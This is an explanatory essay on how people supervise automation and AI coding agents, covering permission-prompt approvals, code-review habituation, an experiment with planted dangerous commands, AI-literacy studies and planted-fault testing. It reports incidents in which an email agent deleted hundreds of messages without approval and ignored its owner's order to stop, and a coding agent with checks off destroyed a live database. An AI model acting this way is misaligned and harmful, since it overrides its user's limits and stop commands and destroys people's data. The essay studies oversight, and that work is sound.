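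Pilots and missile crews don't choose their equipment, so self-selection is a smaller problem for studies of them than for surveys of car owners. But they don't own it in the ordinary sense either, and the studies give little indication of whether they felt it was theirs. The IIHS and MIT volunteers in the Volvo and Tesla experiments drove borrowed cars they hadn't configured, so those experiments are useful evidence that a few weeks of familiarity can change behaviour even without much ownership.

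The systems also changed over time. Auto-GCAS improved over decades, Volvo updated its cars twice during data collection, and the cars in the Tesla study ran 12 software versions. If people rely more on a system after an update, they may be growing complacent, or they may have noticed that it works better. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much each update changed the system's reliability.

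Owners may behave differently from borrowers, but the available comparison doesn't settle whether they do. Reagan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Morando and colleagues that found much more hands-free driving in Teslas than Reagan's team had seen in borrowed Volvos. Tesla owners may have trusted their cars more because they had chosen and paid for them. They may also have had more practice or a system that steered better.

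## Records of people supervising AI coding agents

A programmer who works with an AI coding agent may judge dozens of its actions in one afternoon, while missile crews may go years without a real test of their system. The companies that sell these agents can log every approval and interruption, so their records cover far more people than any study of borrowed cars. Many of these programmers also configured the agent they supervise. But the logs seldom show whether an approved action was a mistake.

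### Approving an action and reviewing code

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that works through a task one action at a time until it finishes or needs help. Before some actions, it stops and displays a permission prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes these prompts as requests to run a command, modify a file or use an outside resource. The operator can approve or refuse the action, and some tools also let her turn off future prompts of that kind.

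Code review usually comes later and concerns the finished product. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a person or an agent submits a proposed change as a pull request. A reviewer reads it and approves it, requests changes or just comments.

A reviewer can still stop a bad edit that got past a permission prompt, but some actions do their damage immediately. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the resulting code. The programmer with the database script therefore has to judge both whether the script is correct and whether it is safe to run now on real customer records.

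Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. Practitioners considered the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, where the agent was running and how familiar they were with the agent. How closely they looked also depended on how much time they had. By their own account, familiarity affects what they approve, but they could not say whether it makes their decisions more accurate.

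### Fewer prompts and more interruptions

Anthropic, an AI company, makes a coding agent called Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions to compare new and experienced users. Users can set the agent to approve all of its actions automatically. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.)

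Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experience made supervision more selective, as one would hope if people had learned where the agent fails.

A sceptic could reply that interruptions must rise once people switch the prompts off. An operator who would have refused a prompt can now object only by interrupting, so she may interrupt more often while paying the same attention as before, or less.

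This seems to be only part of the explanation. If the interruption rate depended only on whether automatic approval was on, and turns were split between the two settings in the same proportions as sessions, the overall figures would imply that people interrupt 1% of turns with it off and 21% with it on. A gap that wide seems unlikely, but many users fall between the two settings because they approve certain commands in advance. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

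Interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If these shares also hold for experienced users, they interrupt to provide context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

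The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, and a turn in which nothing goes wrong needs no interruption, so this figure alone doesn't show that people interrupted too rarely. That depends on how many of the uninterrupted turns contained a mistake they could have stopped.

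The comparison may also mix the effects of experience with differences between people. It covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to switch off the prompts from the start. The default setting matters too, since everyone begins with manual approval and has to discover the alternative.

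There is some evidence that less supervision was justified because the agent had improved. Between August and December, its success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude, the model inside the agent, judged which tasks had succeeded, and employees of the company that builds the agent are not typical users.

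### Does experience improve results?

Giving the agent more freedom would be easier to defend if experienced users got better results from it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) appears to show that they do. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate or greater expertise. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests.

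But expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notices the case it gets wrong. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, so they provide little evidence of how anyone improved with practice. Skill at the task also mattered more than experience with agents in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

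The ratings may also exaggerate the benefit of expertise. Claude rated each user's expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the reverse, and judged success from the same transcript. A session that happened to go well could therefore have made its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, estimated value and subject, but this doesn't remove the problem.

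Knowing the task seems to help most after something has visibly gone wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test, experts reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures concern problems that somebody noticed. If an expert overlooks a bug that the tests also miss, the session can still count as a verified success.

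Experts also have more opportunity to overlook things. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. An expert who caught as many errors per session as a novice could be catching a much smaller share of the errors made.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked individual reviewers instead of comparing new users with old ones. They took 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, 11,429 reviews in all, over about seven months in 2025. They then put the reviews in order of each person's experience and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles:

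| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In a simpler comparison, Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record in half and found a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

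The table also shows that in about half of even the latest reviews, the reviewer only commented, without approving or requesting changes. This makes the approval rate harder to interpret. Someone who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has an approval rate of 33%. If she later approves similar work after one round of comments, her rate rises to 50%, although she has accepted the same amount of code. Fewer rounds could mean less scrutiny or code that needed less fixing.

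Reviewers' approval rate rose for agents' code but fell for code written by people in the same repositories, so they had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues found that in January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work 30.7% of the time and people's work 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about 10 percentage points higher. This comparison covers reviewers as a group because too few individuals had enough reviews of both kinds at both times.

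Better agents would also produce this pattern. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025, which would make their code more acceptable without affecting code written by people. Easier work is a less likely explanation because the typical pull request didn't get smaller, though a change of the same length can be much simpler.

Yu and colleagues tried to rule out better agents as an explanation by testing whether approvals were predicted by the number of reviews a person had done or by the calendar date. Experience predicted approvals and the date hardly did, which is evidence against a steady improvement in the agents that reached all reviewers at the same time. But each person's experience increases over time, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to separate the effects of experience and date well.

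The strongest reason they give for suspecting habituation is that the reviewers who became more approving also commented less, with a correlation of −0.556 between the two changes. They argue that a reviewer whose trust had improved for good reasons would approve more but still inspect the code as closely as before.

This argument has two weaknesses. A reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it than one who wants it rewritten, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if she read every line. Reviewers are also sometimes right to inspect less. In Lijo's model of checking, the time worth spending on a piece of work falls as errors become rarer, so an operator with accurate trust should check a better agent less.

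The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier records to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yu and colleagues suspect that pull requests waited longer in a queue while people spent less time reading them. The delay is little help in testing this, because GitHub records when a review arrives but not how long it took.

They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so the rise in approvals doesn't show whether reviewers' trust was accurate. If the share of the agents' work that deserved approval rose from 28% to 42%, reviewers with perfect judgement would have produced the same rise. If the share stayed at 28%, at least 14 in every 100 of the latest reviews approved work that didn't deserve it. The evidence is consistent with either case, or anything in between.

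An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that people become so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether." If this were common among the open-source reviewers, more than 42% of their reviews would probably be approvals. It may be more common at companies that press their engineers to produce more code.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

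Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment to find out whether people notice a bad request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

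Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

People also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout. This pattern is consistent with habituation, and it is more direct evidence than a rising approval rate because testers should always have refused these commands. Still, each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who had seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

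In this experiment, testers caught few of the commands that the automated check missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, about 15%. The commands that the check missed may also have looked less alarming to people. Using both safeguards would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

The testers still had some ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. According to Anthropic, users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, their sensitivity on the signal detection measure used earlier would be about 0.8, where 0 is guessing. That is well below the programmer's 1.2 in the earlier example, but most of the testers' failure came from a very strong tendency to approve.

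The same caution applies to the automated check, because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block. Without knowing how many of those blocks were needed, it is hard to say how well auto mode separates good actions from bad ones.

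Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for many customers, where it also reported that business users who adopted the mode submitted about 25% more pull requests. The software developer Simon Willison nonetheless found the main conclusion believable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constant prompts tire people out and that an automated check is better, but noted that the check still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of the separate claim that auto mode stops attackers from hijacking an agent with hidden instructions.

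An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, offers some independent support. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

None of this isolates the effect of ownership. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed, and reading every prompt may not have seemed worth the effort. A programmer protecting her own customer records has far more reason to read them, but she may also have seen months of harmless prompts. An experiment in which some testers worked on their own projects and others on a stranger's could show which matters more.

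### Prompts in everyday use

Anthropic also reports that its real customers approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate shows little by itself, since most requests are probably harmless. But customers reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they evidently do read some of what it shows them. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and objecting at that stage saves more work. However, people may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that they are good at finding errors.

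Many users have also stopped seeing most prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely. For these users, the realistic alternative to an automated check is often no check. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A rule written out of fatigue still applies to later commands.

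A comparison of real sessions also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, an AI model graded the harm, and nobody knows how many harmful sessions the safety systems failed to flag.

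### Reading the code but not the commands

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers to find out whether those who carefully review an agent's code also carefully review its actions. The developers had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

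The 61% figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because approving any one of the survey's seven types of action unread was enough to count. It would include a developer who lets her agent search the internet freely but studies every command that could delete something. Developers were somewhat more careful with sensitive files. While 36% often approved internet access or outside tools without close review, 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Even 21% is a lot, since exposing those files could give an attacker access to a company's systems.

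Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve the remaining requests without close review more often, and higher autonomy had no detectable relationship with the use of other safeguards. This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users supervise selectively, since selective operators should look harder at the few things they still check. But the survey didn't cover whether the more trusting developers' agents were also more reliable or had less access to anything valuable.

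Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many prompts they approve. This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, since careless developers may have more incidents of their own to report.

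The clearest exception was developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly which lines an agent has changed. They were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that diffs may give people something concrete to judge. Alternatively, people who like details may read both diffs and prompts.

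The survey also offers evidence on whether trust is specific, which in Lee and See's sense means that it attaches to particular functions. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%. If agents are much better at some activities than others, well-calibrated developers would probably agree more about which activities to delegate. The remaining 70% may partly reflect different things developers have learned about their own agents, but it also includes measurement error.

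These answers are self-reports, and the sample is far from random. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, incomplete submissions and ones completed suspiciously fast. Someone who approves prompts out of habit may not remember doing it, so the true rates could be higher.

### Weeks of success in a test inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, asked a personal AI agent to go through her email inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, but to do nothing without her approval. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate a person's computer and accounts. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent lost the instruction to wait for approval and began deleting emails.

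Yue saw what the agent was doing and told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes the agent's later statement that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Yue said she had come to trust the agent while using it on unimportant email, and that she "got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks."

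This is a clear case of someone trusting a system too much because of its good record, which was accurate but came from a different inbox.

Yue hadn't trusted the agent blindly. She had started with a harmless trial and had told the agent to ask before acting. The second precaution depended on the agent itself, so it stopped working when the instruction disappeared. Because Yue noticed the failure promptly, a stop button that worked from her phone would have helped her more than extra vigilance.

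### The database its owner knew by heart

The other well-documented loss that month involved Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering. The course website stored two and a half years of students' work. He managed it with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases according to a written description, and he teaches Terraform himself. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview published by the software company Rootly, he said he knew the project so well that someone could wake him at night and he would make the change.

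In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev writes that he was using Claude Code to set up a second website on the evening of 26 February. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed laptops and left behind Terraform's state file, its record of what already exists, so Terraform planned to build everything again.

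The agent reported that it would create about a hundred items. Because he knew the project, he recognized that the number should be five or six. Someone less familiar with the system might not have noticed the problem. But the agent was running with permission checks off and had already begun, so he could only stop it partway.

He then told the agent to delete the duplicates and brought over the old state file from his previous laptop. He didn't notice the agent unpacking that file into the working folder, where it replaced the new one. Terraform now had a record of the real website instead of the duplicates. When the agent proposed deleting everything through Terraform because that would be cleaner, he thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. The deletion destroyed the live database and the backups he could see. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a hidden copy and restored the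 data about 24 hours later.

Grigorev would probably have approved a permission prompt if there had been one, because he had seen the proposal and agreed with it. He was mistaken about one fact, which state file was in the folder. His general knowledge of Terraform made the plan look more sensible, because deleting things with the tool that created them is normally good practice. He did not always trust the agent too much, since he had rejected its best advice of the evening.

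Grigorev concluded that he had relied too much on the agent, and told Rootly that he was also overconfident in his own Terraform skills. That overconfidence seems at least as important. He doesn't say how long the agent had worked smoothly beforehand, so his case is weaker evidence than Yue's that repeated success leads to overtrust. But it is a good example of how familiarity can help an operator catch one error and then make the next easier to miss.

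## Comparisons of people who know more and less about AI

Grigorev knew his project and its tools thoroughly, but that is different from knowing about AI. A programmer can understand how companies train language models without having used a particular agent, or use that agent daily for six months without learning how it works. Studies that compare people who know more and less about AI mostly measure general knowledge, so they give little evidence about practice with one system.

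### Advice on aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

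In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested. They randomized whether the suggestion was right, so it was right about half the time under either description.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, using two quiz questions, exposure to AI through news or conversation, and experience with programming and common AI applications. They expected people with no background to avoid AI advice, people with a little to follow it too readily, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. The results roughly matched these expectations. After AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for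 people with the highest.

But only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, and nobody's overall score was above about 0.9. The published coefficients imply that the 16% figure is the fitted curve's value at a score of 1. At 0.9 the curve gives about 19%, nearly the same as for people who knew least.

A bigger problem is that changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing. If they did equally well in the real rounds, their first answer was wrong and the advice right about 23.5% of the time, and a perfect judge would have changed exactly those answers. Participants changed 23% of their answers overall, but that doesn't show they changed the right ones. For the same reason, a rate of 20% is not evidence of algorithm aversion, nor is 25% evidence of automation bias.

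The appendix has better evidence, from people who got at most two practice rounds right. When the AI prompted them to change an answer, the share of changes that went from wrong to right, rather than right to wrong, rose from about 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. Knowledge may have helped the least skilled participants tell good advice from bad, but the measure leaves out good advice they rejected, and few people scored high on AI background.

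How often people followed AI advice also varied with their skill at the task. People with a perfect practice score changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got every practice round wrong. The most skilled people followed the well-tested AI more often than the one still being tested (20% versus 16%), while people with low practice scores followed both about equally.

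### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture. Lauren Kahn also co-wrote the Georgetown report on Patriot and Aegis.

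Cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures include trials in which the AI was right, where such a switch was impossible. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates estimated from the paper's statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The real gap between cadets and the public may be even wider. An AI can't mislead someone who has already made the same mistake, and cadets were right more often, in 77% of practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. If those rates held in the later rounds, wrong advice turned roughly 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's into wrong ones.

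Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was common in both. These rates don't seem to be a sound measure of aversion. The cadets' rate is based on 229 rejections in 516 trials, which is about the number of easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, or 258. Even cadets who were only guessing would already have given the right answer in about 129 of the 258, leaving about 129 in which they could reject correct advice. The count of 229 therefore appears to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

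### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's AI training may explain the cadets' better performance, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its cadets. The cadets also expect to use military technology in their careers, so they may have taken an exercise in identifying enemy aircraft more seriously than civilians did. Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6% completed the survey, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The groups also differed in sex (72% of the cadets were male, compared with 43% of the public) and in technical education, and most of the public sample came from outside the United States.

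The public sample also dates from 2022, three years before the cadets' survey, and many people first used a chatbot during those years. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying the aircraft in the pictures doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. They are right about that, but people's willingness to accept an AI's answer could easily have changed.

The results give some reason to doubt that cadets did better because they knew more about AI. In the model of trials with wrong advice, cadets' odds of following the advice were 0.39 times those of the public (the data are compatible with values from 0.19 to 0.81), after adjustment for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex. AI background itself had no detectable relationship with following wrong advice. The index of AI background is crude, but if knowledge of AI were the cause, one would expect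 the index to explain at least some of the cadets' advantage.

Cadets were also less easily swayed than the public by human advisers. They switched in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, compared with 12.1% and 11.1% for the public. A general reluctance to change one's mind, or greater skill at the task, would explain this at least as well as an understanding of AI would. The adjustment for practice scores may not have removed the effect of skill, since five practice rounds measure skill poorly.

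However, cadets did respond to information about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Lee and See would call this good resolution. Making this distinction couldn't improve the cadets' accuracy here, because both kinds of adviser were right equally often, but it would be useful with real systems.

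The cadets' stated trust would have been a poor predictor of any of this. Their overall trust in AI was slightly higher than the public's (0.61 versus 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). They were more excited about AI and saw more benefits in it, but were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people.

A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to take the AI training a term earlier than others, then give both groups the task before the second group started training. The trial of AI-trained physicians also lacked this comparison, since it included no untrained doctors.

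### Knowing less and wanting it more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite, including all 36 insurance executives the researchers asked. Most of their studies tested factual knowledge with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions, whereas many earlier studies asked people how much they knew.

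In one study, 234 undergraduates took the test and rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not at all to handing in its work unchanged. Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, and knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings. In another study, with 401 participants, those with lower scores also reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

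Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem may find it awe-inspiring and want to use it, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. People with lower scores did agree more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical". But for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more were keener to use AI. Many programming tasks may be of this kind, so the finding doesn't imply that the programmer would use her agent less if she took a course on AI.

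Careless answers could explain part of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random will score badly on a test and is likely to report some use of tools that most people never use. Random answers could also produce the reversal, because they average near the middle of the scale, which is above the attentive answers for tasks that people prefer to leave to humans and below them for tasks that suit a machine. The researchers used attention checks, which should have removed some of these participants. A comparison of 27 countries had a similar result and doesn't have this weakness, but countries differ in many other respects. Adjusting for human development, a combination of income, education and life expectancy, reduced the relationship by about 40%.

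None of these studies measured whether people relied on AI accurately. A student may want a chatbot to write her essay and still know exactly how good the essay will be. People with lower scores rated AI as less capable and feared it more, so their enthusiasm doesn't seem to come from an inflated view of its abilities. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns marketers that talk of magic may lead consumers to overestimate AI. That is plausible, but the studies give no direct evidence for it.

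### Overrating one's own score

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. The higher participants rated their own technical understanding of AI, the more they overestimated their scores.

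The correlation between self-rated understanding of AI and overestimation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The finding has attracted attention because it suggests that education about AI could backfire. Robin Welsch, the paper's senior author, says in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Self-rated skill at critically appraising AI, which sounds more useful for catching errors, had no detectable relationship with overestimation in this experiment and a weak one (0.14) in a second.

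Participants' knowledge was also self-reported, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge. People who tend to think well of themselves will probably overrate both their test scores and their understanding of AI, and the two ratings will then be correlated even if real knowledge has no effect. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how well they managed their use of a chatbot nor how well they did on a science task. A workshop on AI changed their behaviour more clearly than it changed their self-ratings, so a questionnaire would have missed most of the benefit.

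It is also not clear that using AI makes people overrate themselves. In their second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group without AI. People with AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, and people without it by 3.9. The AI group did much better on the test, with 13.3 right answers compared with 9.7.

The people in the first experiment also overrated ChatGPT. They thought it would have got about 17.7 questions right on its own, but it averaged 13.65. Many of them copied its answers, and anyone who does that while expecting it to get 17 or 18 right will expect a similar score themselves. They may therefore have overestimated their own scores mostly because they overrated ChatGPT. The paper doesn't report whether people who claimed to understand AI overrated ChatGPT more than others did, which would help to separate misjudgement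 of the machine from misjudgement of oneself.

For someone who has to approve individual actions, it matters more whether she doubts the right ones. In the second experiment, the confidence of people who claimed more technical understanding was a slightly worse guide to which of their answers were right (r = −0.21). In the first experiment, the correlation was −0.10, which could be due to chance.

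### Programmers who use AI more and trust it less

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, runs a large yearly survey of developers. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Stated trust fell over the same period. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 29% trusted the accuracy of AI in 2025, down from 40% in previous years. (The survey's own results page gives 33% for 2025, along with 46% who distrusted it.)

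Some developers probably learned about AI's faults by using it, but the average could also have fallen because reluctant developers started using AI at work and brought their doubts with them. The survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year. Anyone can take part, and Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample, so even the 30,903 responses that Stack Overflow (2026) received for its latest edition may not represent developers in general.

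Distrust was more common among experienced programmers. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of them highly distrusted AI's output in 2025. They may notice errors that beginners miss. They may also give AI harder work, on which it fails more often. Experience here means years of programming, and the survey question concerns AI tools in general, not the one a developer uses every day.

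A person can reasonably use AI more while trusting it less, as with the programmer who repairs her agent's scripts. The survey doesn't measure the tool's error rate on each developer's own work, so it can't show whether a developer's distrust is accurate.

### Judging the machine and judging oneself with it

These findings seem to conflict mainly because the studies measured different things:

| Study | Measure of knowledge | Outcome |
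|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Short quiz, exposure and experience | Changing an answer after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Similar index, and being a cadet | Following wrong advice |
| Tully and colleagues | Factual test | Wanting or reporting use |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating | Overestimating one's own score |

People who do well on a factual test could easily be different from people who merely feel knowledgeable. High scorers may be unimpressed by a chatbot that writes poems, while people who merely feel knowledgeable may be overconfident about everything. Only the West Point comparison measured how often people followed wrong advice, and its index of AI knowledge didn't predict who would.

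The results could conflict less than they seem to even if every study had used the same test. Suppose the programmer correctly believes that her agent gets 80 of 100 database scripts right. She reviews all 100 and thinks she fixes 15 of the 20 faulty ones, but she fixes only 5. She expects 95 working scripts and gets 85. Her trust in the agent is accurate, but she overestimates their combined result by 10 scripts.

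She already knows how often the agent fails but not how many of its failures she misses, so learning more about how language models work wouldn't correct this mistake.

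## Ways to keep the people who supervise AI alert

A programmer could learn how many of her agent's errors she misses if someone hid known errors in its output and counted the ones she caught. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. A company could also change who approves the agent's actions, what that person sees before deciding, or how often she decides. Researchers have tested few of these measures on people who supervise AI agents, so much of the evidence comes from airports, auditors and banks.

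### Hiding known errors in the work

Airport X-ray machines can insert a recorded picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a real bag, a technique called threat image projection. According to Hofer and Schwaninger, the screener gets a message when she finds the fake item, when she fails to report it within a set time, and when she raises an alarm over a bag with no planted image.

This gives screeners practice at spotting bombs. Most will never see a real one, so their own experience suggests that bags are always safe. People are also more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that imitated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Much of this effect seems to be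 response bias, meaning that people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one.

Planted faults counter that bias by making errors more common. Suppose a programmer has a sensitivity of 1.2, as in the earlier example, 1% of her agent's actions are harmful, and she considers a missed error 20 times as bad as a needless objection. She then does best by catching 23% of the harmful actions and objecting to 3% of the sound ones. Now suppose her employer plants enough faults to raise the share of bad actions to 5%, and she minds missing a planted fault as much as a real one. She should then catch 74% of the bad actions but object to 29% of the sound ones. If each objection takes ten minutes of reading, she spends nearly five hours on needless objections for every 100 sound actions, up from less than half an hour.

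Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed error really is. If it is 20 times as bad as a needless objection, she was already checking the right amount, and the planted faults make her too suspicious. If it is 100 times as bad but she bears only a fifth of the harm, the planted faults make her about as suspicious as her employer should want.

Planted faults also show how well people are doing. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use them to measure officers' detection performance. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study of such data from airport checkpoints, in which performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. An employer could use similar records to decide how many approvals one person should handle in a row.

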